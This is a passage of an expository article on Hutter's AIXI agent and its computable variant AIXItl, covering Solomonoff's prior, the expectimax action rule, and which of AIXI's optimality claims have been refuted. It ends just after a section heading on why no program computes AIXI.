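# AIXI and AIXItl: what optimality means for an agent with limited computation

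## Agents, environments and the definition of AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts in an unknown environment and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward under that weighting. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also defined AIXItl, a computable variant that uses only programs of length at most l and runs each for at most t steps per action. Both agents are claimed to be optimal, but in quite different senses.

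In his 2000 report *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter called the agent AIξ, with a footnote giving the pronunciation "aixi". The Greek letter ξ ("xi") stands for the weighting of environments. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) developed the theory in full, and *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents it as a textbook.

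Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, begins by supposing that computation is unlimited. Perfect chess then becomes trivial, because a program can search the whole tree of possible games, but driving a car does not, because nobody has defined exactly what problem the driver is solving. Hutter offers AIXI as the missing definition for intelligent behaviour in general, although nobody can run such an agent.

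### The agent model

An agent and an environment take turns. In cycle k the agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$. The percept consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history h at the start of cycle k is the sequence of earlier actions and percepts, $a_1e_1\ldots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}$. A policy is a rule that maps each possible history to the next action. Each cycle contains one action and one percept, however long the agent computes before acting.

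Hutter models the agent's policy and the environment as programs p and q, each a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory on tape). Two shared tapes connect them. On one, p writes actions for q to read, and on the other, q writes percepts for p to read. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access, so the environment can neither observe nor damage the agent's computation, and the computation uses up nothing in the environment. Nearly all of the theory assumes this separation, although no physical computer has it.

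Up to this point p and q are mirror images of each other. Reward breaks the symmetry, because the agent's task is to maximise the sum of the rewards it receives and the environment has no task at all. Write μ for the true environment, which may be random, and m for the agent's lifetime in cycles. The value of a policy p, from a history h at the start of cycle k, is its expected future reward:

$$V^{p}_{\mu}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_k + r_{k+1} + \ldots + r_m\,\right]$$

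The expectation is over the percepts that μ may return when p chooses the actions. An agent that maximised only the next reward would fail at many ordinary tasks. In Hutter's example, an agent plays a series of chess games, one move per cycle, and its only reward is a 1 at the end of each game it wins. For most of a game, every legal move has an immediate reward of zero, so an agent that looks one cycle ahead has no reason to prefer a good move to a blunder.

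When μ is known, one can in principle calculate the best policy. Hutter calls the agent that follows this policy AIμ. AIμ is the benchmark for agents that have to learn.

The model places few restrictions on the environment. It treats the whole history as the state, and does not assume that the latest percept reveals everything relevant (the Markov property, on which much of reinforcement learning relies) or that any situation recurs. Hutter considers an agent that might live for $2^{32}$ cycles and have $2^{65536}$ possible pairs of action and percept, so that practically no situation recurs. Methods that learn by revisiting states, or by grouping similar states together, therefore need some further assumption. Hutter does assume that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, that rewards lie between zero and some maximum, and that the agent plans over a finite number of cycles. AIXItl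 depends on the lower limit of zero.

### Lifetime and discounting

If the designer knows how long the agent will run, the lifetime m should be set to that number. Usually the designer does not know, and one common remedy is to discount rewards by multiplying the reward of cycle k by $\gamma^k$ for some γ below 1. One can read γ as the probability that the agent survives each cycle. Discounting makes infinite sums finite, but it introduces a time scale of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ cycles, which is as arbitrary as m.

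Hutter also considers discounts without a fixed time scale. If the weight of a reward falls as a power of k, the agent's effective horizon grows in proportion to its age. He remarks that people behave a little like this, since someone aged k seldom plans for more than perhaps the next k years. He prefers a discount so slow that the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

Letting the lifetime m go to infinity can produce an agent that never receives any reward. Suppose that an agent can earn l days of holiday, each worth a reward of 1, by first working $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row without reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days off, for a total reward of 100. Alternating 2 days of work with 4 days of holiday earns only about 73. The longer the lifetime, the longer the best opening spell of work, and in the limit the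 agent works forever. AIμ has this problem too, even though it knows the environment perfectly. A finite m avoids the problem and keeps the formulas readable, so the definition of AIXI below uses one.

### Solomonoff's prior

AIμ requires the true environment μ, which a learning agent does not know. AIXI replaces μ with a probability distribution that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for the narrower purpose of predicting sequences.

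Fix a universal Turing machine U, a machine that can run any program when given it as a string of bits. The length ℓ(q) of a program q is the number of bits in that string. Programs carry a code in which none is the beginning of another, so U can tell where a program ends. Now let a fair coin supply the bits. A particular program of ℓ(q) bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the probability that the output of U begins with x:

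$$\xi(x) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Solomonoff's sum includes every program that fits the data. For the data 010101, one such program prints 01 over and over, and another prints 010101 and then only ones. If the first takes 10 bits and the second 14, the first has 16 times the weight, which shifts the prediction for the next symbol towards 0. Hutter connects this method to two old maxims. Keeping every program that fits follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation consistent with the observations, and giving short programs most of the weight follows Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

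The prior ξ needs little data to learn a sequence that a short program generates. Suppose a program of K bits generates the actual sequence. That program always fits the data, so it stays in the sum that defines ξ, and the probability ξ gives the sequence so far never drops below $2^{-K}$. This probability is also the product of the probabilities ξ assigned to each symbol in turn, so it at least halves whenever ξ assigns less than one half to the symbol that comes next. That can happen at most K times, however long the sequence runs.

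Solomonoff proved that if any computable distribution μ generates a random sequence, the probabilities ξ assigns to the next symbol converge to those of μ. The expected squared error, summed over all future symbols, stays below roughly $0.35\,K(\mu)$, where K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. For a distribution that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is about 350, plus or minus a constant that depends on U.

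### A prior over environments that respond

A sequence is an environment that pays no attention to the agent. To cover the rest, Hutter lets the programs read actions. An environment program q takes $a_1$ and prints $e_1$, takes $a_2$ and prints $e_2$, and so on, so that a percept can depend on earlier actions but never on later ones. The universal mixture ξ then becomes

$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_k \mid a_1\ldots a_k) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_k)=e_1\ldots e_k} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

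ξ assigns probabilities to what the environment returns given the agent's actions, but not to the actions themselves. Hutter mentions one alternative to AIXI's approach that he could not rule out, which is to treat actions as further random output of U and then condition on them.

Every q in the sum is deterministic, but the sum also covers environments that involve chance. For instance, a fair coin tossed for ten cycles gives the same percepts as an equal mixture of 1,024 deterministic environments, each with one sequence of heads and tails written into it. Hutter shows in general that the sum over programs agrees, up to a constant factor, with a sum over probabilistic environments ρ, each with weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$.

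The probabilities that ξ assigns to the next percept can add up to less than 1, so ξ is called a semimeasure. This happens because some programs print a few percepts and then stop, or run for ever without printing another. Their weight counts towards the history so far but not towards any continuation of it.

Convergence carries over as well. Along the history that actually unfolds, ξ's predictions of the percepts that follow the agent's actions approach those of μ. But ξ may stay wrong forever about an action the agent avoids, since no data arrive to correct it. This problem does not exist in sequence prediction, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

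### The action rule

AIXI is the policy with the highest value under ξ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it out in a single line. With $e_i$ for the pair of observation and reward, the action in cycle k is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left[r_k+\ldots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

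The line is easiest to read from the right-hand end. The last sum collects the programs that turn the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$ into the percepts $e_1\ldots e_m$, and adds up their weights. The actions and percepts before cycle k have already happened, so they are fixed, and the later ones are hypothetical. A program contributes only if it reproduces the entire real history and then continues in the hypothetical way under consideration. All of AIXI's learning takes place here. There is no separate learning procedure: a program that contradicts the latest percept drops out of the sum, and the survivors keep the weights they had from the start. Their share of the total rises because the total has shrunk. (To turn weights into probabilities one would divide by the weight of all programs that fit the history. The rule leaves this out, because dividing every option by the same number does not change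 which is largest.)

The term to the left of the weights is the total reward along that hypothetical future, from now to the end of the agent's life. Multiplying this total by the weights and adding over futures gives an expected reward.

AIXI plans by alternating maxima and sums. Each sum averages over the percepts the environment might return, which the agent does not control, and each maximum picks the agent's best action. The operations follow the order of events, so the maximum over $a_{k+1}$ stands to the right of the sum over $e_k$. This means the agent chooses its next action separately for each percept it might receive in cycle k. The scheme is usually called expectimax. It is nearly the same as the minimax scheme used in game-playing programs, but it takes averages at the levels where minimax has an opponent minimise.

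If all the maxima came before all the sums, the agent would have to commit to a complete list of actions before seeing any results. It could still plan, but its observations would be useless to it because they could not change the list.

AIXI's rule can also be written as a ranking of whole policies instead of single actions, and Hutter proves that both forms produce the same actions. Each policy program p that agrees with the history gets the score $\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,V^{pq}$, where q runs over the environments that fit the history and $V^{pq}$ is the reward that p collects in environment q from now to the end of its life. AIXI then takes the action chosen by the highest-scoring program. This form is less convenient for calculation, but AIXItl starts from it because a policy program has a length and a running time.

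The definition of AIXI leaves open the lifetime or discount, the sets of actions and percepts, and the universal machine U. Switching to a different U changes the length of every program by at most a constant number of bits, and Hutter counted this choice among the unimportant details. Later results on AIXI's optimality make that view hard to defend.

### An example with two environments

In a simplified example, the class contains only two environments, q1 and q2. Their programs are 3 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can take action L or R. L gives a reward of 0.6 in either environment, while R gives 0 in q1 and 1 in q2.

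With one cycle left, L is the better choice because it gives a reward of 0.6, while R gives 0.2 on average. An agent that considers only the current cycle makes the same comparison every time, so it always chooses L. It never learns which environment it is in, because L gives 0.6 in both. Both programs therefore continue to fit the history, and their weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

Now give the agent n cycles. Always taking L earns 0.6n. The alternative is to try R once and act on the result. A reward of 0 eliminates q2, and the agent takes L for the remaining n − 1 cycles. A reward of 1 eliminates q1, and the agent stays with R. The expected total is

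$$0.2 + 0.8\times 0.6\,(n-1) + 0.2\times 1\,(n-1) = 0.68n - 0.48$$

The two plans tie at n = 6, where each has an expected total of 3.6. At n = 7 the test is expected to earn 4.28 and the other plan 4.2, and at n = 100 the totals are 67.52 and 60. So with more than six cycles left, the action rule picks R, even though R has the lower expected reward in the cycle in which the agent takes it. Each cycle of delay lowers the expected total by 0.08, so the agent tries R at once.

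Exploration follows from maximising expected reward over the whole horizon, provided that later actions may depend on earlier percepts. The alternation of maxima and sums allows this dependence. The agent needs no curiosity bonus or occasional random actions, which designers of reinforcement learning systems often add. An agent that had to fix its list of actions in advance would compare 0.6n for "always L" with 0.2 + 0.6(n − 1) for "R once, then L", and would never try R, whatever the value of n.

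Hutter compares the agent's problem to bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The traditional Bayesian solution puts a uniform prior on those chances and maximises the expected total over many pulls. The gambler tries unfamiliar machines early on for the same reason that the agent here tries R. AIXI uses weights on programs instead of a uniform prior.

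In the example, the value of the test depends heavily on the ratio of the two weights. The test loses 0.6 if the true environment is q1 and gains 0.4 in each of the n cycles if it is q2. Each extra bit in the program for q2 doubles the number of cycles needed to make the test worthwhile, so lengthening q2 from 5 bits to 10 raises the threshold from 6 cycles to 192. An agent with a lifetime of 150 cycles would then take L throughout, which is the correct choice under its prior. If q2 were the true environment, the agent would receive a total reward of 90, compared with 150 for an informed agent, and no percept would point to the mistake.

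The example is also easy for the agent in that a single trial of R settles the question and does no lasting harm. AIXI's full class contains environments in which testing the wrong action once closes off all later reward. Whether AIXI explores enough across that class is a question about its optimality, and the rule alone does not settle it.

### Cycles and computation

A learning agent can be slow because it needs many cycles of interaction before it acts well, or because it needs a lot of computation to choose each action. Hutter treats the first problem, data efficiency, separately from the second, computation time, and says this separation makes an elegant theory possible.

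A task can take AIXI only a few cycles to learn but still require an impractical amount of computation. Suppose the environment presents a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, together with the public key, and rewards the agent for producing the original text. The public key is the product of two large primes, and anyone who has the primes can decrypt the message quickly. A short program can do this by factoring the key and then decrypting the message. Because the program is short, it has a high weight in ξ, and AIXI would need only a few cycles to identify it. But factoring keys of realistic size takes so long that no practical amount of computing would finish it.

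AIXI's action rule does not account for the computation it requires. The weight of an environment program q depends on its length in bits, ℓ(q), but not on its running time. A 100-bit program that answers at once has the same weight as a 100-bit program that computes for longer than the age of the universe between percepts. The rule also doesn't limit the computation used for planning. With two actions and four possible percepts, each cycle can go eight ways, so a plan over 10 cycles involves about a billion possible futures, and a plan over 20 cycles involves about a billion times as many. For each future, the rule requires a sum over all programs consistent with it, which no algorithm can compute exactly, however much time and memory it has.

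Hutter originally expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no program could learn or solve problems significantly faster, with speed measured in cycles of interaction. He later described AIXI as a formal definition more than an algorithm. It is a proposal for how an agent should use the percepts it has received, and it does not account for the computation this requires.

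## In what sense AIXI is optimal, and which claims have been refuted

No policy has a higher expected reward under ξ than AIXI, because Hutter defined AIXI as the policy that maximises this quantity. The significance of this result depends on ξ, which is one of many possible weightings of environments. A property that mattered regardless of the choice of ξ would be a stronger recommendation, and Hutter proved or conjectured several. One has since turned out to be false, and another holds for every policy, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from the rest.

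Work on these properties mostly uses discounted rewards, with a weight $\gamma_k$ for the reward of cycle k, and rescales value to lie between 0 and 1:

$$V^{p}_{\mu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_k r_k+\gamma_{k+1}r_{k+1}+\ldots\right],\qquad \Gamma_k=\gamma_k+\gamma_{k+1}+\ldots$$

A value of 1 means the maximum reward in every remaining cycle, and 0 means no reward in any of them. $V^{*}_{\mu}(h)$ is the highest value that any policy can reach from history h in environment μ.

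### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. Suppose another policy did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in one. Every environment in the class has a positive weight in ξ, so that policy's average under ξ would be higher than AIXI's, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

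Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy, not only AIXI, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival seems to dominate a policy p, however foolish p is, the two must choose different actions after some history h that is possible under both. The class includes an environment that replays the percepts of h and then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is p's, and reward 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than p in this environment, so it does not dominate p.

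This "buddy environment" belongs to the class even if p is not computable, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. It has finitely many states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes.

An agent that always takes the same action is therefore Pareto optimal in the same class as AIXI. Hutter's theorem is still correct, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other agent. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), rejects Pareto optimality as a useful notion for this reason.

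### Self-optimisation

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy self-optimising in a class of environments if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of the class, along every infinite history. This is a strict requirement because it covers histories that the policy itself would never have produced.

Hutter proved in 2002 that if a class of environments has a self-optimising policy, then the policy that maximises expected reward under a mixture over that class is also self-optimising. The designer can therefore use the Bayesian mixture without knowing what the good policy looks like. The theorem covers, for example, ergodic Markov decision processes (environments where the latest percept reveals the state and the agent keeps returning to every state), provided that the agent's effective horizon grows without limit.

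The class of all computable environments has no self-optimising policy, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI itself. Two environments are enough to show why. In both, action L gives a reward of 1/2. Action R gives 0 in one and 1 in the other. An agent that has only taken L cannot tell which environment it is in. With a geometric discount $\gamma^k$, trying R at once loses $(1-\gamma)/2$ if R gives 0, and never trying it loses 1/2 if R gives 1. For any waiting time in between, the two possible losses add up to at least $(1-\gamma)/2$, however long the agent has already run. With γ = 0.9 the sum never falls below 0.05, so the policy cannot approach the optimum in both environments.

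A growing horizon would solve this case, since the agent would give up an ever smaller share of the remaining reward for one test. But the full class also contains environments where R gives reward only after the agent has taken it for a sizeable part of its horizon, and there the reward lost to a test grows with the horizon.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring the intelligence of a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Leike and Hutter write the score as

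$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(p)=\sum_{\rho} w_{\rho}\,V^{p}_{\rho}=V^{p}_{\xi}$$

where $w_\rho$ is the weight of environment ρ and the values are those at the start of the agent's life. AIXI has the highest score. (Hutter's name for this property was "balanced Pareto optimality".) It is the same fact as before, that AIXI maximises expected reward under ξ, except that the formula now also ranks every other agent.

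The ranking would mean more if it depended less on the universal machine U. In prediction, the choice of U does little harm because it changes the bound on the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence by only a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that the effect of U on the score has no similar limit. They use the fact that mixing ξ with any single environment in the class gives another universal mixture, as long as ξ keeps some weight.

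Suppose AIXI's first action under ξ is L, and that in some environment starting with L leads to a reward of 0 forever, while starting with any other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A new mixture gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and ξ a weight of 0.001. Under the new mixture, the AIXI that uses ξ scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

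Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the universal mixture that defines the score is chosen to suit it. If the measure stays fixed but AIXI is built from a different mixture, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, which is the score of an agent that minimises expected reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

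### The dogmatic prior

The results for arbitrary computable policies use what Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior. Given a fixed computable policy p, even one as crude as "always take L", this prior makes AIXI follow p.

Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent's actions agree with p. At the first action that differs, ν switches to a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Because p is computable, ν belongs to AIXI's class. Now pick a small number δ and form the mixture

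$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows p, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept, so experience cannot shift weight from one to the other. The share of ν stays at $1/(1+\delta)$, or about 99% for δ = 0.01.

If the agent keeps following p after a history h, ν and ξ give the same predictions, so the expected value is $V^{p}_{\xi}(h)$. If it deviates from p, the ν part contributes nothing, and the ξ part contributes at most its weight, $\delta/(1+\delta)$, because values never exceed 1. With δ = 0.01, deviating has an expected value of at most about 0.0099. So whenever the expected value of following p exceeds 0.01, the action chosen by p is the only optimal one.

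Suppose that L in fact gives a reward of 0.3 in every cycle, and R would give 1. The agent takes L, and its estimate of L settles near 0.3. It compares 0.3 with 0.0099 and takes L again. The belief that R leads to hell is false, and taking R once would refute it, but because of this belief the agent never takes R. Avoiding R still maximises expected reward under ξ'.

Leike and Hutter consider sequence prediction and bandit problems. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and p is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third right, which is worse than random guessing. In a bandit problem, AIXI with such a prior can stay forever on any machine that gives some reward. However, an agent that looks only one cycle ahead does succeed at sequence prediction, because threats about the more distant future have no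 effect on it.

They also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles, under which all policies are equally good. The modified machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. Averaged over all settings of those bits, the agent's percepts do not depend on its actions.

One can object that nobody would choose such machines. The machine behind the indifference prior has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime, and Leike and Hutter agree that both machines should count as unnatural. But a natural machine is hard to define. One could require that it and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. For the dogmatic prior with δ = 0.01, the simulation takes 7 extra bits in one direction. The other direction takes roughly the length of a description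 of p, δ and the standard machine, which is short if p is "always take L". So the requirement does not exclude simple dogmas, and it does not specify which machine should be the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the probability distribution his method requires does not exist.

The objection still has some force. The theorem proves that bad universal machines exist, but it does not show how AIXI would behave on an ordinary one. It rules out a proof that AIXI does well on every universal machine.

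### Asymptotic optimality

An agent in an unknown environment cannot act perfectly from the start, but we can require it to do so in the limit. Lattimore and Hutter distinguish a strong and a weak version of this requirement. A policy p is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, in every environment μ of the class, the gap $V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{p}_{\mu}$ goes to zero along the history that p produces. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first n cycles goes to zero as n grows. The weak version permits infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of cycles they take up goes to zero.

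Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including those that involve chance. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 and published further results against it in 2013. His argument shows that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property in this class, whatever the choice of U. The key step is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. After enough experience, it gives so little weight to its remaining doubt about a neglected action that testing the action would lower its expected reward. In some environments in the class, that action later starts to yield more reward, and an agent that has stopped exploring will not find out.

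AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the true value, but AIXI can fail to recognize that another policy would do better.

Would another agent succeed where AIXI fails? Lattimore and Hutter studied this for deterministic computable environments, and most of their answers are negative.

With any computable discount, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. Suppose that in one environment, action L gives a reward of 1/2 and action R gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making runs of R that carry a quarter of the remaining discount weight. Suppose a second environment is identical up to that point, but R gives a reward of 1 after one such run. The agent never makes another run that long, so it sees the same percepts in both environments. Its value stays at 1/2 or less, while an agent that kept taking R would have a value of at least 3/4.

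No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal either. For any computable policy p, there is an environment that computes the action p would choose and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent acts differently. An agent that follows p receives no reward in this environment, while the optimal value is 1. Lattimore and Hutter point out that such an environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and that the world does not generally seem to be adversarial in this way. The proof does not cover agents that use true random numbers, though Lattimore and Hutter think randomness is unlikely to help.

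Whether any policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal depends on the discount. With $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, half of the weight remaining at cycle k lies beyond cycle 2k, so the effective horizon is proportional to the agent's age, a pattern Hutter had compared to human planning. An environment can withhold a reward until the agent has chosen R in every cycle from k to 2k. An agent that keeps running such long tests loses a fixed fraction of its cycles to them, while one that stops misses the reward. No policy, computable or not, is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal with this discount.

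A geometric discount keeps the horizon constant, which let Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that succeeds with probability 1. The agent adopts the first environment that fits the history from a list of all deterministic computable environments, and acts optimally for it. At each cycle k, it also has a 1/k probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log k cycles. The bursts eventually become longer than the horizon, so if the adopted environment is seriously wrong, a burst will sooner or later include the actions that expose the error. Exploration takes up roughly a hundred of the first million cycles, and its share keeps shrinking. No algorithm can find the first environment that fits, so this agent is not computable either.

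In his 2013 thesis, Tor Lattimore added exploration directly to a Bayesian agent. His agent, BayesExp, has phases in which it maximises expected information gain instead of reward. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in stochastic as well as deterministic environments, for any U, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, found a repair that needs no separate exploration phase. It goes back to a method that Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933. The agent keeps the same weights on environments as a Bayesian agent does, but uses them differently:

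1. Draw one environment at random, with a probability equal to its current weight.
2. Follow the policy that would be optimal in that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights with the percepts received, and draw again.

A Thompson sampling agent can escape the dogmatic prior. With δ = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred yields an environment other than ν. If R is the best action there, the agent takes R, and the first positive reward that follows rules out ν permanently. AIXI averages over all environments before it acts, so the 1% weight on environments other than ν never changes its action.

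Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal *in mean* in any countable class that contains the true environment, which means the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. Equivalently, for any positive threshold, the probability that the gap at cycle k exceeds it goes to zero as k grows. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the weak assumptions about the class probably make one impossible.

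The guarantee holds even when the horizon is proportional to the agent's age, where weak asymptotic optimality cannot be achieved. A test that takes up a fixed fraction of the agent's life significantly lowers its average whenever it occurs, but the expected loss still goes to zero if such tests become less and less likely. Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues give an example in which, with probability 1, the agent keeps exploring forever and loses at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$ in value each time it explores.

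They also warn that asymptotic optimality "has to be taken with a grain of salt". An agent that falls into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, because its value of zero is the best still possible. Worse, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since there might be a large reward inside. If R really did lead to hell, Thompson sampling would eventually go there, and the dogmatic AIXI would be right to avoid it.

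To prove a guarantee about total reward, Leike and colleagues must also assume recoverability. Suppose one agent acts as badly as possible until cycle k and then switches to the optimal policy, while another acts optimally throughout. In a recoverable environment, the value the first agent loses relative to the second shrinks as k grows. In such environments, and with a suitable discount, the average reward per cycle of Thompson sampling approaches that of the best informed policy. Recoverability is a strong assumption under a geometric discount, because the horizon does not grow and the environment must allow ever faster recovery.

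Even without traps, exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a class of bandit problems with one safe machine that gives a reward of just under 1, and n others, of which one gives exactly 1 and the rest give nothing. If n is 100 and the safe machine gives 0.999, an agent that maximises expected reward stays with the safe machine and loses 0.1 over 100 cycles compared with a player who knows which machine is best. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. Over 100 cycles, most people would choose the agent that maximises expected reward, even though it lacks the asymptotic guarantee.

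### The guarantee as stated in 2026

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, uses AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. The paper says that AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, and calls this "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal". It adds that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior. This correctly states the only optimality property that remains for action, which holds by construction.

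They are less cautious about exploration and about the choice of machine. They say that AIXI implicitly solves the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward, and that it stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain. AIXI does solve the trade-off if "solves" means that it does what is best under ξ. But Orseau used the fact that AIXI stops exploring to refute its asymptotic optimality.

Genewein and colleagues repeat the usual argument that the choice of universal machine is irrelevant in the limit, because one machine can simulate another with an interpreter of fixed length, though they concede that the choice may matter in practice. The argument is sound for prediction, but an interpreter of 7 bits was enough to keep an agent that chooses its own actions on one policy indefinitely. They suggest collecting as much data from interesting sources as possible. This would help if the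 data included unpunished departures from p, because one positive reward after such a departure eliminates ν. But a universal mixture can just as well favour an environment that starts punishing departures only after the training data end.

### What a good approximation inherits

A computable agent can come close to AIXI in expected reward. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table that stores the action AIXI would take after every possible history of the first k cycles. After that, the agent can do anything. With a geometric discount of γ = 0.99, rewards after cycle 460 add less than 0.01 to the value, so a table for 460 cycles scores within 0.01 of AIXI. Such a table exists for every universal mixture, although no general algorithm can fill it in.

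If the mixture is the dogmatic ξ', the approximation is dogmatic too. Suppose a computable agent's value under ξ' is always within 0.1 of AIXI's, and following p has value 0.3. Leaving p has value at most 0.0099, so an agent that left would fall short of AIXI by about 0.29. This exceeds the permitted 0.1, so the agent has to stay with p. An agent with a permitted error of 0.5 could try R and might discover that R gives a reward of 1. Using more computation to reduce the error would prevent the agent from trying R, because the error is measured under the same prior that keeps AIXI from trying it.

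## Why AIXI cannot be computed, and what limiting its environments achieves

AIXI with a fixed lifetime is trivially computable, because a finite lookup table can store its actions. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no single program can take the lifetime m as an input and always return AIXI's actions. They also worked out how far AIXI is from being computable, which depends on how the agent chooses between equally good actions and how it counts rewards over an infinite future.

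### Levels of computability

A number is computable if a program can produce it to any precision requested in advance. π is computable because a program can print as many of its digits as requested and then stop. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls such quantities "estimable", since "computable" is ambiguous for real numbers.

A number is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below. An example is the probability Ω that the universal machine U halts when a fair coin supplies its program. We can approximate Ω by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(q)}$ to a running total whenever a program q halts. The total rises towards Ω, but if it has reached 0.6, we can't tell how much is missing, because a 3-bit program that is still running may halt later and add 1/8, or it may run forever.

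A quantity is limit-computable if a program can approach it by revising its answer in either direction. For example, a program can determine in the limit whether another program halts. It outputs "no" at first and changes its answer to "yes" if the other program halts. The answer is eventually correct for every program, but a "no" never becomes certain. Leike and Hutter compare such procedures to anytime algorithms, which can be stopped at any moment to get a preliminary answer. That answer is close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough, but how long that takes is unknown.

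Some questions are harder still, such as whether a given program halts on every input. A program may halt on the first million inputs and still run forever on the next. No procedure, even one that can revise its answer, eventually settles on the right answer for every program. Getting further requires a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program halts.

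Logicians rank such questions in the arithmetical hierarchy by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in them. "This program halts" means there is a step at which it stops. "This program halts on every input" means for all inputs there is such a step, which adds one alternation. Δ₁ contains the computable questions, Δ₂ the limit-computable ones, and Δ₃ those that would be limit computable with a halting oracle. Δ₄ is one level higher.

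Leike and Hutter hold that a model of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable. Otherwise no ordinary program can approach it, and they think it would be useless for guiding practical research.

### The universal mixture and its predictions

The universal mixture ξ is lower semicomputable for the same reason as Ω. One can run every environment program on the actions taken so far and add each program's weight to the total once it has printed the right percepts. The value of ξ remains uncertain because programs that are still running may yet print them.

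To choose an action, AIXI needs the probability of the next percept given the history. This probability is the weight of the programs that fit both the history and the next percept, divided by the weight of those that fit the history. As the computation continues, the estimates of both weights can only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall.

Suppose that the programs found so far to fit the history have a total weight of 1/8, and half of this weight predicts a reward of 1 next, so the estimate is 0.5. If a slow program of weight 1/8 is then found to fit the history and predicts a reward of 0, the estimate falls to 0.25. If another slow program of weight 1/4 is found to fit and predicts a reward of 1, the estimate rises to 0.625. The estimate can move in both directions, but it converges as more programs are found, so the conditional form of ξ is limit computable. Leike and Hutter's companion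 paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), proved that no algorithm can approach the corresponding probabilities in sequence prediction with estimates that only rise or with estimates that only fall.

### Why no program computes AIXI

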